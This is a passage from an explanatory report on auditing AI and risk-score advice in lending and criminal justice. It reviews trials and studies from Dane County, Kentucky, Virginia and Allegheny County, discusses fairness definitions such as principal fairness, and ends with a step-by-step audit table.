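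The bank still can't tell whether the equal opportunity gap has narrowed. The advice raises the acceptance rate among repayers by 7 ÷ R(A) in group A and 7 ÷ R(B) in group B, where R is the number of people in the group who would repay. From the table, the bank knows only that R(A) is between 68.5 and 88.5 and R(B) is between 42 and 92. The gap could have widened by as much as 2.6 percentage points or narrowed by as much as 8.8. With the true values, R(A) = 80.5 and R(B) = 71, it narrows by 1.2.

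The *ratio* of the two rates is easier to measure, because the unknown numbers cancel. Acceptance among repayers rose by 20% in B and 11% in A, so B's rate is now closer to A's in relative terms. A bank that plans to audit equal opportunity with a trial like this could state its target as a ratio.

To measure the gap itself, the bank could lend to a random tenth of the people it would normally refuse. For every 200 applicants, it would lose about 5, nearly as much as demographic parity cost, and would learn whether nine of those people repaid. A bank might accept that loss for a few months, but a court would find it harder to justify releasing a random tenth of the people it thought dangerous.

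The AI-alone arrangement is also hard to test because nobody in the trial receives the AI's decision. The bank can check the outcome if the AI would refuse someone the officer accepted, but not if it would accept someone she refused. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. An AI stricter than the human is much easier to judge this way than a more generous one.

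### Bail hearings in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score for people who have just been arrested. It uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender, to rate the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return to court.

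*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, so prosecutors couldn't choose which group a case went into. The early data cover the first arrests of 1,891 people.

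| Share required to post cash bail | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 16% |
| Men | 26% | 28% |
| White | 23% | 25% |
| Non-white | 27% | 26% |

The gap between men and women rose from about 5 points to 12, while the gap between white and non-white people fell from about 4 points to 1. Chance could explain both changes, because the 95% margin of error, calculated from the trial's counts, is about 9 points for the change in the gender gap and 8 for the change in the racial gap. A trial of nearly 2,000 people is therefore too small to detect a moderate effect on fairness.

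These rates also don't account for differences in what people would do if released. If men are more likely to miss court, some of the gap between men and women may be justified. Imai and colleagues use another definition of fairness to allow for this.

### Equal treatment for people who would respond alike

*Principal fairness* requires a decision maker to treat people alike if the decision would affect them alike, whatever group they belong to. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, sort people by what would happen under each possible decision. In bail, where D = 1 means detention, that gives four types. With R for the type, the condition is

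P(D = 1 | R, G = A) = P(D = 1 | R, G = B) for every type R

Their example has 500 people in each group.

| Type | Offends if released | Offends if detained | People in A | People in B | Detained, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | no | no | 150 | 200 | 20% |
| Preventable | yes | no | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | no | yes | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Dangerous | yes | yes | 150 | 100 | 80% |

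The judge satisfies principal fairness but detains 50% of A and 44% of B, which violates demographic parity. Among people who would offend if released, the judge detains 66% of those in A and 62% of those in B, because a larger share of those in A are the dangerous type.

To apply principal fairness to loans, a bank needs an outcome that exists whether or not it lends. It could use whether the applicant is in financial difficulty a year later, but not repayment, which requires a loan. Equal opportunity puts everyone who would repay into one category, whereas principal fairness would separate those who need the loan to avoid financial difficulty from those who would avoid it anyway.

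Principal fairness requires only equal treatment across groups, so a judge who detained 80% of safe people in both groups could satisfy it. Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem about dominated policies also covers a version of it. In practice, nobody can observe a person's type, because each person is either released or detained.

A trial can still reveal something about the types. Imai and colleagues assume that a harsher decision never makes anyone more likely to offend or miss court, which rules out the backlash type. Under that assumption, anyone who gets a signature bond (release on a signed promise) and then turns up in court must be the safe type for missing court. This describes 487 of the 943 people whose judge had no PSA and 484 of the 948 whose judge had one, so the PSA barely changed how the judge treated safe people.

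Comparing groups *within* a type requires knowing how many people of that type each group contains, the same obstacle the bank met with equal opportunity. Imai and colleagues estimate these numbers by assuming that their data include everything relevant that the judge knew. This assumption is doubtful because the judge also read a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. They tested how much hidden information would matter and found their results largely stable, though less certain for women.

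Their model suggests that the PSA made the judge treat men more harshly relative to women of the same type, most clearly when the outcome was violent crime. The PSA had no clear effect on racial differences among men. The gender result is uncertain because only 109 of the 1,891 people committed a violent crime, and very few of those were women.

### The final results

The trial continued until the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Seeing the score changed judges' decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But the share of people who committed a new crime did not differ significantly (28% with the PSA and 27% without it). Missed court dates, days in jail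 and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the PSA may have given the judge little useful information. They also estimate that bail affects the behaviour of only about 5% of people arrested. If so, even perfect advice about bail could do little for public safety, although it could still spare people unnecessary bail.

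The same tool has coincided with larger changes elsewhere. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Mecklenburg County in North Carolina released more defendants after adopting the PSA and related policies, with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. Because the county also changed its policies, the PSA may not have caused these results.

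Ben-Michael and colleagues used the early Dane County data to ask what would have happened if the PSA had made the decisions. When the judge decided without seeing the PSA, the two disagreed in 30% of cases, and the judge was usually more lenient. This made the PSA fairly easy to assess, because the people it would have treated more harshly had been released and their behaviour was on record. Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people. With violent crime as the outcome, the judge's decisions were better as long as preventing one such crime was worth less than about three unnecessary bail orders. Above that value, the data didn't show whether the judge or the PSA was better.

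They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama3, a language model released in 2024, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge in every group. Much stronger models now exist, but given the same inputs, they would still lack the information the judge heard in court.

### Advice that gives the decision maker cover

Advice can change decisions without giving the decision maker new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges already heard whether each defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of defendants. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

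The score stayed the same, so high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, could serve as a comparison group. Relative to them, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. For cases just below the high-risk cutoff, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. The same could happen in a bank. Suppose a loan officer's manager blames her for defaults, so she treats each one as costing 6 instead of 3. Her break-even probability is then 6 ÷ 7, about 0.86, and she refuses applicants with a 0.85 chance of repaying. If the AI recommends those loans and her manager can no longer blame her, her break-even probability returns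 to 0.75 and she accepts them. The lender's total rises from 36 to 56, but the gap in acceptance rates also grows, from 20 points to 30, because group A has more applicants at 0.85.

In Kentucky, Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges with more Black defendants responded less to it. A gap can arise this way even if every judge treats both races alike. Suppose two counties have the same number of cases and each releases 30% of moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The recommendation raises that rate to 50% in a county where 80% of defendants are white, and to 35% in one where 80% are Black. Across both counties, the rate becomes 47% for white defendants and 38% for Black defendants, a gap that auditing each judge separately would not reveal.

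Risk scores can also make people more cautious. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. In the bail task, seeing a risk score made participants react more strongly to differences in risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention. In the loan task, it made them more reluctant to lend. A score can therefore improve someone's estimate of p while also changing the threshold she compares it with. The experiment shows that this effect is possible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is among professionals, because the participants had no training and nothing at stake.

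### Overriding the advice

Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the state's risk assessment but systematically departed from its recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration. In their simulations, judges who followed every recommendation would have imprisoned fewer people but given young people longer sentences.

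That trade-off helps explain the overrides. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending gives them high risk scores, but many judges think youth makes a person less to blame. A judge who overrules the tool for a 19-year-old may be pursuing that other aim, yet an audit that measures only reoffending would count her decision as an error. Other overrides are harder to justify. Albright notes that Stevenson and Doleac's results, like her own, suggest judges may be more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score.

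In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrides seem to have helped. Workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from government records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

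The county later discovered that a fault had given some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, used the fault as a natural experiment. Workers' decisions moved closer to the scores after the tool arrived. But workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the call and could look at the family's records.

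The tool didn't significantly change racial or socioeconomic disparities in investigations. Decisions based on the score alone would have produced much larger disparities than the workers' decisions did. This is good evidence that workers moderated the tool's effect, but smaller disparities don't necessarily make the decisions fairer. An investigation may protect a child or put a family through a needless ordeal, so an auditor also needs to know which investigations were justified.

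### Why the results differ

| Setting | What changed | Effect on decisions | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County (Griffin and colleagues) | A random half of hearings had a score and recommendation | Modest move towards the advice | No significant change by race |
| Kentucky (Albright) | Judges who already had scores got recommendations | Lenient bail up by about half in marginal cases | Wider gap between Black and white defendants |
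| Virginia (Stevenson and Doleac) | Judges got a risk assessment | Sentences changed, with systematic overrides | Longer sentences for the young if judges had always complied |
| Allegheny County (Fogliato and colleagues) | Hotline workers got a score | Closer to the score, with fewer errors followed | No significant change, but smaller than with the tool alone |

Part of the difference is that some humans have information the tool lacks. Hotline workers had heard the caller, so their overrides could correct the score. Overrides made without such information are more likely to reflect habit or prejudice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges also respond to irrelevant cues, such as a defendant's demeanour. An auditor therefore can't conclude much from a high override rate without checking whether the overrides were right.

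The tool's accuracy also matters. In the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, pretrial tools gave a person who went on to offend or miss court a higher risk score than a person who didn't 64% to 73% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A judge who has read the case file may learn little from such a score.

Incentives explain why the Kentucky recommendation had a large effect without any new information. They also make results hard to apply in other settings. Judges who face re-election may welcome protection from blame that hotline workers don't need, and a loan officer paid by the number of loans she makes may ignore advice to refuse one.

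The effect of the AI's advice also depends on how fair the officer is without it. If she underestimates group B, the advice may close the gap between groups, but if she is already fair, it can only open one. The same AI could therefore have opposite effects at two banks, so a bank can't rely on another bank's audit.

### An audit procedure

The size of the trial limits how small a change the audit can reliably detect. If acceptance rates are near 50% and half the applicants belong to each group, the bank needs about 3,100 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the gap, and about 12,500 for a five-point change. If only a tenth of applicants belong to B, both numbers nearly triple. A result of "no significant change" in a smaller trial does not show that the advice is harmless.

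| Step | What the auditor does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the aim | Write down the utilities, the fairness condition and the largest acceptable loss before seeing results | The bank chooses its measure after the results arrive |
| 2. Check the scores | Test calibration for each combination of group and human confidence | The same score means different repayment rates in A and B |
| 3. Record the baseline | Have officers record a decision and their confidence before they see the AI's advice | Nobody knows how large the gap was without the AI |
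| 4. Randomise the advice | Show it for a random half of cases, or to a random half of officers | Officers can choose which cases come with advice |
| 5. Count every final decision | Include cases that the AI settled alone and those it passed to a human | The report covers only the AI's recommendations |
| 6. Examine the overrides | Compare them by group, by officer and by the direction of the advice | Officers follow favourable advice more often for A than for B |
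| 7. Deal with missing outcomes | Report a range, or lend to a small random sample of refused applicants | The bank treats everyone it refused as a defaulter |
| 8. See who gained and lost | Report acceptance rates and welfare in each group as well as the gap | The gap narrows only because A does worse |
| 9. Repeat | Test again after any change to the model, the officers' incentives or the way cases reach them | Officers' unaided decisions have drifted towards the AI's |
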